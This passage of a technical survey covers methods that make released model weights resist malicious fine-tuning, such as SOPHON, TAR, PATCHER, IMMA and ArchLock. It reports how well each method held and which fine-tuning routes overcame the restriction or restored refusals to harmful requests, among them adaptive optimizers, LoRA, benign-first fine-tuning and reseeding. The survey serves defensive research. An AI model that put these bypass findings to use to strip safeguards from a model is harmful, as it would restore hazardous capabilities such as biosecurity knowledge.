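| Theme only, with rewritten prompts | 23.7% | 92.9% |

Without the rewriting step, accuracy on military vehicles was 38.6%, so the variety of the generated pictures matters a good deal. The restriction also spread to a related subject, as all versions reduced accuracy on a set of video-game weapons more than on ordinary vehicles or animals. Heat maps suggest this happened because the original encoder recognised tanks largely by their gun barrels, whereas the version trained with labels relied on the tracks.

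The main limitation of EncoderLock is that Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who can send images to the encoder and receive features but can't see or change its weights, like a customer of an online service. Someone who downloads the encoder can fine-tune all of it, and they did not test whether EncoderLock's changes to a few thousand weights would survive that.

### Pruning against full fine-tuning

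In *Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024), four of the same researchers did consider an attacker who holds the whole model. They started from the fact that pruning, which shrinks a network by setting some weights to zero, also affects how well it transfers. When they removed the smallest weights from a network trained on USPS, heavy pruning made it a worse starting point for learning other digit collections, though light pruning sometimes made it a better one. Heavy pruning also badly damaged accuracy on USPS itself, so they needed a way to choose which weights to remove with both domains in mind.

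Their loss rewards error on restricted data up to a cap, much as NTL does, and adds a term from Fisher discriminant analysis:

R = γ · (Σ distance of each class's average from the overall average) / (Σ distance of each image from its own class's average)

All distances are between features of restricted images, and γ is a weight. R is large when the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. Lowering R pulls the class averages together and scatters the images around them, until the classes overlap. The overlap addresses the problem with confident error, where consistent mislabelling leaves each class in its own cluster and brief fine-tuning can correct the labels. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two classes of equal size, some network minimises R and makes the classes indistinguishable. They pair each image in one class with an image in the other and give both the same features. They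 don't prove that training will find such a network, or that images outside the training set would overlap too.

To choose which weights to remove, they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps the network's weights W alongside a second, sparse copy Z, and a running record U of the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

W ← the weights that minimise L(W) + (ρ/2)‖W − Z + U‖²

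Z ← the values that minimise λ‖Z‖₁ + (ρ/2)‖W − Z + U‖²

U ← U + W − Z

The first step trains the network while pulling it towards the sparse copy. The second shrinks every entry of W + U towards zero by λ/ρ and sets any smaller entry to exactly zero. The third strengthens the pull wherever the network and the sparse copy still differ. Training counteracts the pull on weights that matter for permitted accuracy, because losing them would raise the loss, but it doesn't stop weights that help only with restricted data from going to zero. The process continues until it has removed the desired share of the weights, by default up to 99%.

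### Learning curves instead of single scores

Ding and colleagues judge the result with a sample-wise learning curve, which plots test accuracy against the number of restricted examples used for training, on a logarithmic scale. They draw one curve for fine-tuning the released model and another for training the same network from random weights, then measure the area between them. The area is positive if the attacker does better by fine-tuning the released model and negative if the attacker does better by starting from scratch.

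A single accuracy figure can mislead. Fine-tuning on very few examples may fail because the task is hard, whether or not the defence works, and high accuracy after fine-tuning on many examples doesn't prove that the released weights helped, since a network trained from random weights might do as well. The area is close to Henderson and colleagues' measure of the head start at n examples, added up over many values of n. But their measure assumes the attacker uses the best fine-tuning method available, while Ding and colleagues' curves use one standard recipe. The area can also hide a head start at small sample sizes if the model does badly enough at large ones.

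On the twenty pairs of digit collections, with VGG-11 and full fine-tuning, the areas were all positive for both NTL (0.16 to 1.64) and CUTI-domain (0.68 to 2.12). Pruning gave negative areas for 16 of the pairs. Its worst results, about 0.5 each, came from pairing Street View numbers with synthetic digits, which are similar to each other. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table shows accuracy on USPS after an attacker fine-tuned MNIST models on 10% of the USPS data.

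| Weights trained | Learning rate | NTL | CUTI-domain | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 79% | 56% | 29% |
| All | 0.0001 | 73% | 95% | 32% |
| All | 0.00001 | 60% | 96% | 21% |
| Final layer only | 0.001 | 79% | 18% | 28% |
| Final layer only | 0.0001 | 69% | 73% | 25% |
| Final layer only | 0.00001 | 26% | 7% | 13% |

With CUTI-domain, training only the final layer at the lowest learning rate gave 7% accuracy, but full fine-tuning at that rate reached 96%, so testing only the first setting would have made the restriction look effective. Pruning remained effective under all six settings.

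Pruning worked less well on harder images. With ImageNette permitted and ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, restricted, accuracy on the dogs was 43.7%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on them directly. With the tasks swapped, the pruned model still reached 68.7% on ImageNette and lost about six points on its permitted task. Pruning also left clearer clusters in encoders trained by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data). Ding and colleagues suspect that this kind of training separates classes more strongly to begin with.

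### Searching for an architecture

Fine-tuning normally changes a network's weights but keeps its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, look for an architecture that can learn the permitted task well and other tasks badly. They choose the architecture a that minimises

L_S(a, W_S) − β·Σ L_T(a, W_T)

where W_S and W_T are the best weights that training can find for the permitted task and for each restricted task T. The second part is the developer's worst case, since it assumes the attacker trains the network as well as possible.

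Training every candidate on every task would take far too much computation, so ArchLock estimates which of two architectures would do better. It uses seven zero-cost proxies, quantities that take only seconds to compute on an untrained network, such as the size of its gradients on one batch of data. No proxy is reliable alone, so ArchLock uses the majority result. Zhou and colleagues train a small predictor on these results. It takes two architectures and a list of numbers describing a task, and predicts which architecture would do better. If the developer doesn't know the attacker's task, ArchLock generates ten descriptions similar to the permitted task's, because an attacker gains most from transfer between similar tasks. An evolutionary search then repeatedly makes small changes to promising architectures, favouring those that rank high on the permitted task and low on the others.

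Zhou and colleagues report that ArchLock reduces transferability by up to 30% on one benchmark and 50% on another, as measured by an architecture's rank among all the candidates. With CIFAR-100 permitted and the restricted task known, the chosen architecture's average rank on the other two tasks, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from the 99.9th percentile to the 68.7th. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.2% to 89.1%, about the same drop as on the permitted task (73.3% to 71.2%). The drop on the reduced ImageNet was larger, from 46.5% to 37.3%. Zhou and colleagues argue that a lower rank makes the model unattractive to attackers, but an attacker who wants a working classifier has little reason to care how the model ranks among 15,000 alternatives.

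They also ran no fine-tuning, and instead looked up each architecture's results in two public benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and TransNAS-Bench-101, which record how thousands of small networks perform after training on each task. These results show how well an architecture can learn a task, but not whether weights trained on the permitted task give it a head start. The head start matters more, because an attacker who trains from scratch can use any architecture.

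### Adding and retraining parameters

ArchLock's worst case covers every setting of the weights in one architecture, but an attacker can also change the architecture, for example by adding a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. The larger network can do everything the original could, so its best possible fit to the restricted data is at least as good as the original's.

Pruning has a similar weakness, because a pruned weight in a released file is a zero that the attacker can change. LoRA would change these zeros automatically, because the correction it adds to a weight matrix is generally non-zero almost everywhere. Ding and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and final-layer training, but not LoRA, adding layers or replacing the zeros with random values. Hong and colleagues' NTLBench includes none of the three methods in this section, so the evidence for them comes almost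 entirely from their developers.

Some structural changes are especially easy to reverse. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dividing one layer's weights by a large number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number. In a common type of network, this slows training without changing the outputs, but an attacker can spot the imbalance and rescale the layers.

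### At the size of a language model

ArchLock's proxies take so little compute that a developer could probably calculate them for large language models. Checking how well the chosen architectures perform would be much harder, because Zhou and colleagues could look up their networks' actual performance in a table, and a comparable table for large language models would require a full pre-training run for every entry. The developer would also have to choose the architecture before pre-training, so the method could not protect an existing model.

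A more basic problem is that ArchLock depends on different architectures doing well on different tasks. Its effect on ranks was smaller on NAS-Bench-201, where architectures that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A language model learns permitted and restricted subjects the same way, by predicting text, so there is little reason to expect an architecture to learn general biology well and virology badly.

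Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, restructure existing language models so that all fine-tuning takes more memory or computation, rather than restricting particular domains. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces certain blocks in the model with chains of about 140 to 150 thin layers, and trains each chain to reproduce the output of the block it replaces. A user who only runs the model can discard each layer's result after the next layer has used it. Fine-tuning needs those results again to compute gradients, so it must store or recompute them.

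Fine-tuning the locked version of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to its best loss took at least 6.4 times as much computation as reaching the same loss on the original. Freezing the new layers or using LoRA did not make fine-tuning efficient again. The conversion lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%. An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the chains. This takes roughly as much computation as locking the model did, but only one attacker has to do it.

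## Training against simulated fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights will probably fine-tune them, so a developer can simulate this before release. The methods in this section repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on restricted data, measure how well the copy does, and change the original weights so that the next copy does worse. This reverses the goal of meta-learning. The best-known meta-learning method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few training steps. Here the developer looks for starting weights that make the restricted task hard to learn.

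### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues made an early attempt at this with an algorithm they named meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Its inner loop simulates an attacker. It attaches a head for the harmful task to the current weights θ and takes K fine-tuning steps, which give the weights θ₁ to θ_K. The outer loop then updates the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇[ℓ_d(θ) − (1/K) Σ ℓ_h(θₖ)]

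Here η is the learning rate, ℓ_d is the error on the task the developer wants to keep, and ℓ_h(θₖ) is the error on the harmful task after k simulated steps. Because the sum covers all K steps, the update favors weights that keep this harmful-task error high throughout the simulated attack, not only at its start.

MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker by training its head and learning rate to reduce the harmful-task error, while training θ to increase that error. Before measuring the loss, it fits a small linear correction to the model's outputs so that training doesn't reward confident errors, such as simply reversing the two labels.

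Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using the professional biographies with neutral pronouns. They wanted to keep the model's ability to identify professions but block it from learning to identify gender. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they searched over learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and frozen layers in 50 fine-tuning trials. They chose the settings that did best on the full evaluation set, and this favours the attacker. They repeated the search six times.

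At every dataset size, the protected model learned to identify gender about as well as a randomly initialised network. An older method, which removes information from the features without simulating any fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned. Simulating only 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to protect against attackers who took up to 1,000. The protected model also learned to identify professions from a few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, though MLAC had already trained it on professions.

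This is good evidence that simulating the attack matters, but the setting was easy for the defender. The model was tiny, the blocked task had two possible answers, and the attackers did not use adapters. Henderson and colleagues also expect that an attacker could get around the defense by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the pre-training.

### SOPHON's two loops

Deng and colleagues applied the same idea to larger image models. SOPHON aims to minimise

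−E[L(φ(f_θ))] + μ·E[L(f_θ)]

The first average is the error on restricted data after a fine-tuning procedure φ, and the second is the ordinary error on permitted data. The constant μ sets the balance between them. Since φ is a long training process with no simple formula, SOPHON approximates the solution by alternating between two loops.

The fine-tuning suppression loop first picks the settings for an attack: a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², a batch size between 50 and 250, and whether to keep the model's final layer or replace it with a random one. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on restricted data for K = 50 steps, scoring the copy on other restricted data after each step. It adds up the 50 scores and updates the original model's weights to make the total worse.

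SOPHON's normal training reinforcement loop takes an ordinary training step on permitted data to repair the damage that training against simulated fine-tuning does to the model's performance on permitted tasks. In the standard settings, SOPHON runs each loop once per round for 800 rounds.

Updating the original weights requires knowing how a change in them would affect the copy's error many steps later. For a single fine-tuning step with learning rate η, the exact gradient is

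(I − ηH)·∇L(θ₁)

where θ₁ are the weights after the step and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Every further step multiplies in another such factor. A Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so SOPHON drops these factors. It computes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it directly to the original ones. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this first-order approximation may make the method less accurate.

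### Losses that settle down

The obvious way to score the copy is by its cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label. The original weights are then trained to increase this score. NTL needed a cap to keep this kind of reward under control. Deng and colleagues explain the instability using the gradient with respect to the correct class's score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The size of this gradient is 1 − p, so it grows as the model gets worse, and each increase in error leads to a larger push in the same direction. In their failed runs, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

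Inverse cross-entropy avoids this. SOPHON minimises

−ln(1 − p)

which also pushes p towards zero, but its gradient for the same score has size p. When p is 0.01, the push is 0.01 instead of 0.99, so training slows down as it approaches its goal.

The uniform-output loss has a different goal, which is to make the model give each of C classes the same probability:

−(1/C) Σ ln(C·pⱼ)

Its gradient for class j is pⱼ − 1/C, which reaches zero when the model gives every class equal probability. Deng and colleagues used these two losses in more than 200 training runs and saw no instability.

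Only inverse cross-entropy uses labels, so it penalises only features that help to predict race. It can therefore block racial classification of faces and leave other classifications working. The uniform-output loss is low only when the model gives every answer the same probability, so Deng and colleagues expect it to block every classification of faces. They argue this from the formulas, and their classification experiments used objects and digits rather than faces. Race and gender classifiers may well share features, in which case blocking one would also harm the other.

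Diffusion models, which generate images, need a third loss. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to a picture, and it creates new pictures by repeatedly removing predicted noise. Its usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. The gradient of that loss grows with the error, so increasing the loss is unstable for the same reason as before. SOPHON instead minimises the squared size of the prediction, which trains the model to predict no noise on restricted images and therefore to leave them as noisy as they were. The gradient of this loss is twice the prediction, so it shrinks to zero as the prediction does.

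### What SOPHON withstood

In the main test, Deng and colleagues protected a 54-million-parameter classifier trained on ImageNette and then fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 by the number of passes through the training data.

| Starting point | Before | 1 pass | 5 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.3% | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
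| NTL model | 10.3% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON model | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Random weights | – | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |

NTL delayed the attacker by a few passes and then made almost no difference. When the attacker trained only a new final layer, the NTL model was a better starting point than the original, reaching 56.2% accuracy compared with 44.5%. SOPHON held that attack to 10.4%. SOPHON also did less damage to the permitted task. It reduced accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%, while NTL reduced it to 90.2%.

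SOPHON gave similar results with four other networks and with four other restricted datasets, where accuracy after fine-tuning stayed between 8.8% and 19.6%. For image generation, Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and restricted it from learning celebrity faces. The protected model began with an error of 0.990 on faces, close to the 1 that comes from predicting no noise. After 20 passes its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch, but the protected model's error was still falling when they stopped.

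The main test used momentum, a simple optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). Many people prefer adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. With three of these, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30. Adam then reached 75.6% and Adadelta 78.8%, about 10 and 13 points better than training from scratch, which Deng and colleagues define as partial success for the attacker.

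They point out that the attacker needed 40 to 50 passes to get there, about ten times the effort of training from scratch. For a small classifier, that is still little computation. Adam succeeded even though SOPHON had used it in all its simulated attacks. The real attack differed mainly in length, running for roughly 12,500 steps instead of 50. With the third optimizer, Adagrad, the average was 49.8% but the standard deviation over five runs was 32 points, which suggests that some runs overcame the restriction completely while others made little progress.

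### Immunizing image generators

Text-to-image models raise the same problem, since people fine-tune them to copy living artists or produce sexual images. Artists can alter their pictures before publication so that models learn poorly from them, but every artist has to do this. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) shifts the burden of protection to the developer who releases the model.

IMMA also uses two nested problems:

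maximise L(θ, φ*) over θ, where φ* minimises L(θ, φ) over φ

In the inner problem, the attacker adjusts φ, which may be a LoRA correction, a new word in the model's vocabulary or some of the model's own weights, to make the model produce the unwanted concept. In the outer problem, the defender changes the model's weights θ so that the attacker's result is poor. Zheng and Yeh change only the cross-attention layers, where the model combines the text with the image.

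Solving the inner problem fully in every round would take too long, so IMMA takes a single gradient step. But it carries φ over between rounds, so the simulated attack gradually becomes stronger. When Zheng and Yeh restarted φ each round, the attacker could relearn the concept. When they left out the inner problem and just raised the loss, the model also produced poor images after someone fine-tuned it for an unrelated object.

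The main IMMA experiment started from versions of Stable Diffusion from which an existing method, ESD, had erased one of ten kinds of object. An image classifier recognised the erased object in only 1.3% of the pictures these models produced. After three passes of LoRA training, the figure rose to 45.5%, so the erasure had been superficial. With IMMA, the figure rose only to 2.2%. For parachutes, the figures after LoRA were 91.0% without IMMA and 0% with it.

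As a side effect, recognition of the nine other kinds of object fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% in the model with garbage trucks erased. One likely reason is that IMMA has no equivalent of SOPHON's repair loop, and its objective doesn't reward good pictures of other things.

IMMA was less effective in other tests. For eight artists' styles, it lowered the similarity between generated and reference pictures by 16% to 31% on one measure, but by only 1% to 9% on another. IMMA was also tested against DreamBooth, a method that teaches the model a specific object by training part of its weights. There it lowered similarity on the second measure by an average of 2.3%, and for two of the ten objects it made the attack slightly more successful. Zheng and Yeh mainly studied protection against one concept at a time.

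In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues retested IMMA as a baseline for their own method. LoRA recovered Van Gogh's style within 10 passes, with or without IMMA. IMMA worked better against nudity. The original Stable Diffusion produced 346 detections of nudity on a set of 205 prompts, and ESD reduced this to 59. After LoRA training, the count rose to 311 without IMMA and 128 with it. IMMA preserved much of the reduction, but the count still more than doubled. IMMA made a larger difference to nudity in this retest than in Zheng and Yeh's own experiment, where nudity after LoRA was 80% below the original model's level with IMMA and 60% below without it.

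### TAR and hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought simulated fine-tuning to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR, starts by suppressing the restricted knowledge with a technique that needn't resist fine-tuning. For text on a subject such as biosecurity, it trains the model's internal activations to match random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token, or piece of text. Then 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks minimise

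λ_TR·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain·L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after up to 64 steps of fine-tuning, L_TR measures how far the restriction has failed, and the two λ are weights. L_retain is the model's ordinary error on permitted text plus the squared distance between its activations on that text and those of the model before this stage. The second part helps to keep the model's general abilities in place.

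For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to raise the attacker's cross-entropy, as MLAC does, up to a limit. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising entropy instead kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, so this objective is close to SOPHON's uniform-output loss.

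Simulating 64 steps for a model of this size takes a lot of compute, and simulating separate attacks of every length would take far more. TAR therefore runs one attack and measures L_TR at intervals, for example every four steps, treating each point as the end of a shorter attack. Like SOPHON, it uses a first-order approximation to update the original weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. LLMU, an existing method for removing knowledge, had the best result after attack among the four alternatives they tested.

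| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | LLMU after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

Most of this resistance came from the simulated attacks. Without them, biosecurity accuracy after attack was 61.6%. Longer simulations also helped. As Tamirisa and colleagues increased the length from 8 steps to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer. The training also caused a general loss of knowledge. The biosecurity model's accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. Where the restriction held, the attack also left the model's general accuracy low, so an attacker would have known that something was wrong.

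TAR was less effective at keeping a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. On average over five attacks, prompts designed to get around the refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

Tamirisa and colleagues made two corrections that affect how far their results can be trusted. First, the data meant to preserve permitted abilities originally contained a good deal of restricted material, so prompts alone could still elicit the knowledge. They cleaned the data and retrained the models. Second, a software fault had made the test attacks use data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they fixed it, the defence still held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on how the attacker happened to shuffle the data. In independent tests, Rosati and colleagues restored biosecurity accuracy to above 60% in about 65 to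 125 steps at four of the five learning rates they tried.

### Reusing a long attack

Longer simulations may give better protection, but they would take a lot of compute in TAR and SOPHON, which run a new simulated attack for every update to the original weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which runs a much longer attack and reuses it many times. PATCHER protects the model's refusals but does not try to remove hazardous knowledge.

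It first fine-tunes a copy of the model for 300 steps on harmful answers and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ)

where L is the error on a dataset of safe responses to harmful requests, and α is 0.5. The first part trains the model to go on refusing after someone has added the harmful change to its weights. The second keeps it refusing as released. After 15 such cycles, PATCHER has taken 4,500 simulated attack steps. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would have taken 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, or 1.55 times when the two stages ran in parallel on separate processors.

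The researchers justify this with two bounds on σ, the relative error in the gradient used for training. The true gradient describes how a change in the original weights affects safety after the real attack. If σ is below 1, a small enough training step in the estimated direction still improves that safety. For an attack of T_test steps with learning rate η, and a simulated attack of T_train steps, the first bound is

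σ ≤ η[M₋·T_test + M₊·G·(T_test − T_train)] + terms in η² and higher

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits the ratio between the sizes of those gradients. The part with M₋ comes from the first-order approximation, and lengthening the simulation does not reduce it. The other part shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The second bound covers reuse. Keeping the same δ for k defence steps adds only

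η²·M₋·M₊·T·k

where T is the length of both attacks. Since η is small, η² is much smaller, so some reuse should do little harm.

These upper limits show why the design is reasonable but don't prove that it works. They assume plain gradient descent, with the same harmful data and learning rate in the simulation as in the real attack, whereas PATCHER uses a variant of Adam and real attackers choose their own data. The experiments partly follow the predicted pattern. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection and simulating 300 gave much more, but adding steps beyond that helped less and less. Reusing δ for 500 steps instead of 200 made little difference, but going from 500 to 1,000 raised the rate of harmful answers on one test from 11.0% to 18.2%.

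The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Attackers fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, in that order. The harmful examples in PATCHER's simulated attacks came from a different part of BeaverTails.

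| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 / 38.8 / 58.6 | 18.2 / 18.1 / 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 / 29.8 / 66.6 | 37.1 / 18.8 / 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 / 25.2 / 71.1 | 71.4 / 15.7 / 57.3 |

The protection was strong when the attacker's examples resembled those in the simulation, but weaker otherwise. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO, the protected model gave harmful answers on AdvBench 71.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary model. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the ordinary model.

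Even the BeaverTails result depends on which language model judges the answers. The figures in the table come from Qwen3-Max, which rated 51% of answers harmful with ordinary training and 21% with PATCHER, averaged over the three sets of requests. When the researchers repeated the comparison with four other models as judges, the averages were between 14% and 22% for ordinary training and between 10% and 17% for PATCHER. PATCHER had the lower average with all five judges, but with the other four it reduced the number of harmful answers by only about a quarter.

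The researchers also ran TAR, which did worse than ordinary refusal training on this model. After the BeaverTails attack, 91.2% of its answers on AdvBench were harmful. This is weak evidence against TAR because the researchers started from a model that had not yet learned to refuse and gave TAR's tamper-resistance term a weight of 4.0, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had used 0.1 for refusals.

The researchers also varied other parts of the attack. When they replaced the mathematics problems with general instructions, models trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers 43% of the time on average. With programming instructions the rate was 36%, and with ordinary training it was 49% in both cases. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 brought the average to 64% with PATCHER and 80% with ordinary training. When the attack used another optimizer, RMSProp, the rate with PATCHER was 45%.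 PATCHER's advantage almost disappeared when the attackers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, to make harmful answers more likely than refusals before some further ordinary fine-tuning. In two versions of this attack, the rates were 45% and 42% with PATCHER, and 47% and 41% with ordinary training.

### Training against a sample of attackers

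All these methods train against the attacks that the developer thought to include. MLAC, SOPHON and TAR minimise an average over that sample, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defence can do very well on average and still fail. Henderson and colleagues' measure of an attacker's head start accounts for this by taking the maximum over every fine-tuning method the attacker has the resources to use.

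How well protection extends beyond the simulated attacks seems to depend on what the attacker changes. It has extended best to longer fine-tuning. In MLAC, a model trained against 16 simulated steps resisted 1,000 real ones, and in TAR, a model trained against 64 resisted 500. Protection has been less reliable when the attacker changes the data, learning rate or training loss.

TAR's early training did not include attackers who fine-tune the model on harmless text before moving on to biosecurity. Such attackers restored accuracy to 58.7%, well over twice the level of guessing. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. That average therefore includes attacks of a kind that TAR had trained against. They take the improvement as a sign that developers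 can patch weaknesses as they find them. This is true before release, but afterwards an attacker can keep using the unpatched version.

Simulating more varied attackers should help, but each one takes more computing power, and there are far too many combinations of data, optimizer, learning rate and loss to cover. The developer also needs examples of the restricted task for the simulation, and collecting them is itself risky when the task involves weapons-related knowledge.

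A defence can work by placing the model in a bad local minimum, a point where the error on the restricted task is high but every small change makes it higher. Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON in these terms. Rosati and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt this approach. Drawing on theoretical work about deep networks, they argue that such points are rare, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that an attacker can escape them by adding random noise to the training steps. The theory rests on simplified networks, but SOPHON's results with Adagrad fit it quite well. If some runs escape and others don't, an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds and keep the best model.

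## Slowing optimization on restricted tasks

A developer who can't remove every good solution to the restricted task may still be able to make fine-tuning very slow to reach one. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, and the shape of the loss around the released weights determines how much progress each step makes. The methods in this section change that shape before release. They draw on classical results about how quickly gradient descent converges, so researchers can prove more about them than about training against simulated attacks. Researchers have also proved a limit on what some of these methods can achieve.

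### A narrow valley

Picture the loss as a landscape, where the weights give the position and the error gives the height. A model with only two weights, x and y, might have the loss

L = ½(ax² + by²)

If a is much larger than b, the loss surface is a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point, where both weights, x and y, are zero. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 − ηb. If η is above 2/a, every step overshoots the floor and lands higher up the opposite side, so training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress along the gentle direction slow. With η = 1/a, x reaches zero in one step, but y is only multiplied by 1 − b/a, which is close to 1.

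Here a and b measure curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. For a network with many weights, the Hessian matrix describes the curvature in every direction. Its singular values give the amount of curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Its condition number, κ, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so κ is a/b for the valley and 1 for a round bowl.

The approach relies on a standard bound, which Zheng and colleagues use as their starting point. For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and a suitable fixed learning rate,

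‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w₀ stands for the starting weights, w_t for the weights after t steps and w* for the best weights. Reducing the right-hand side a hundredfold takes about 44 steps if κ is 10 and about 4,600 if κ is 1,000. When κ is large, the number of steps is roughly proportional to it.

### Raising κ for one task only

Zheng and colleagues try to make κ high for the harmful task and keep it low for the permitted one. Their theory covers an attacker who trains only a new linear head, using squared error. The feature extractor is a square matrix θ that multiplies each input. If X is a matrix with one harmful input per row, the Hessian for the attacker's head is

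H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

apart from a constant factor. K records how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. Suppose that, as measured by K, harmful inputs vary ten times as much along direction A as along direction B, and permitted inputs do the reverse. Both tasks then start with a κ of 10. If θ stretches direction A by √10, κ rises to 100 for the harmful task and falls to 1 for the permitted task.

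This works because the two datasets vary in different directions. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the datasets' main directions match perfectly, in the same order, no θ can raise one condition number and lower the other. The formula also doesn't include labels, so with squared error the method can distinguish between kinds of input, but it can't make one classification of a set of faces hard to learn and leave another classification of the same faces easy.

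Zheng and colleagues' definition of an immunized model uses κ to compare how hard each task is to learn from the model's features and from the raw data. To meet it, training minimises the ordinary permitted loss plus two extra terms. If σ stands for the singular values of the relevant Hessian, these are

R_well = ½(σ_max² − average of σ²), for the permitted task

R_ill = 2 / (average of σ² − σ_min²), for the harmful task

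R_well reaches zero when all the singular values are equal. R_ill falls as the smallest one drops further below the rest. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on R_well alone lowers κ for the permitted task if the largest singular value is unique, and that a small step on R_ill alone raises κ for the harmful task if the smallest is unique. They acknowledge that these guarantees may not hold during training, which combines both terms with the ordinary loss.

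### From house prices to ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues first tested linear models on house sales data. The permitted task was to predict lot size, and the harmful task was to predict the sale price of houses in a different zoning category. Compared with the raw data, immunization multiplied κ by 18.9 for the harmful task and by 0.05 for the permitted one. Using R_ill alone raised κ for both tasks, by factors of 90 and 72, so the method is selective only when it includes the other term. On 90 pairs of tasks made from handwritten digits, immunization multiplied κ by an average of 6.3 for the harmful task and 0.15 for the permitted one.

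They then immunized two deep networks, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The harmful tasks were identifying car models and the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows how many times larger or smaller κ became and how ImageNet accuracy changed.

| Network | Harmful task | Harmful κ | Permitted κ | ImageNet accuracy |
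|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | Countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT | Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT | Countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

These are modest obstacles. If the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, an attacker needs about two or three times as many steps to train a single layer on the immunized ResNet18. Zheng and colleagues' main measure of success divides the change in κ for the harmful task by the change in κ for the permitted task. This makes the effect look bigger, because a method can score well mostly by making the permitted task easier. On the house data, a simpler method scored 93 even though it raised κ for the harmful task by a factor of only 1.5.

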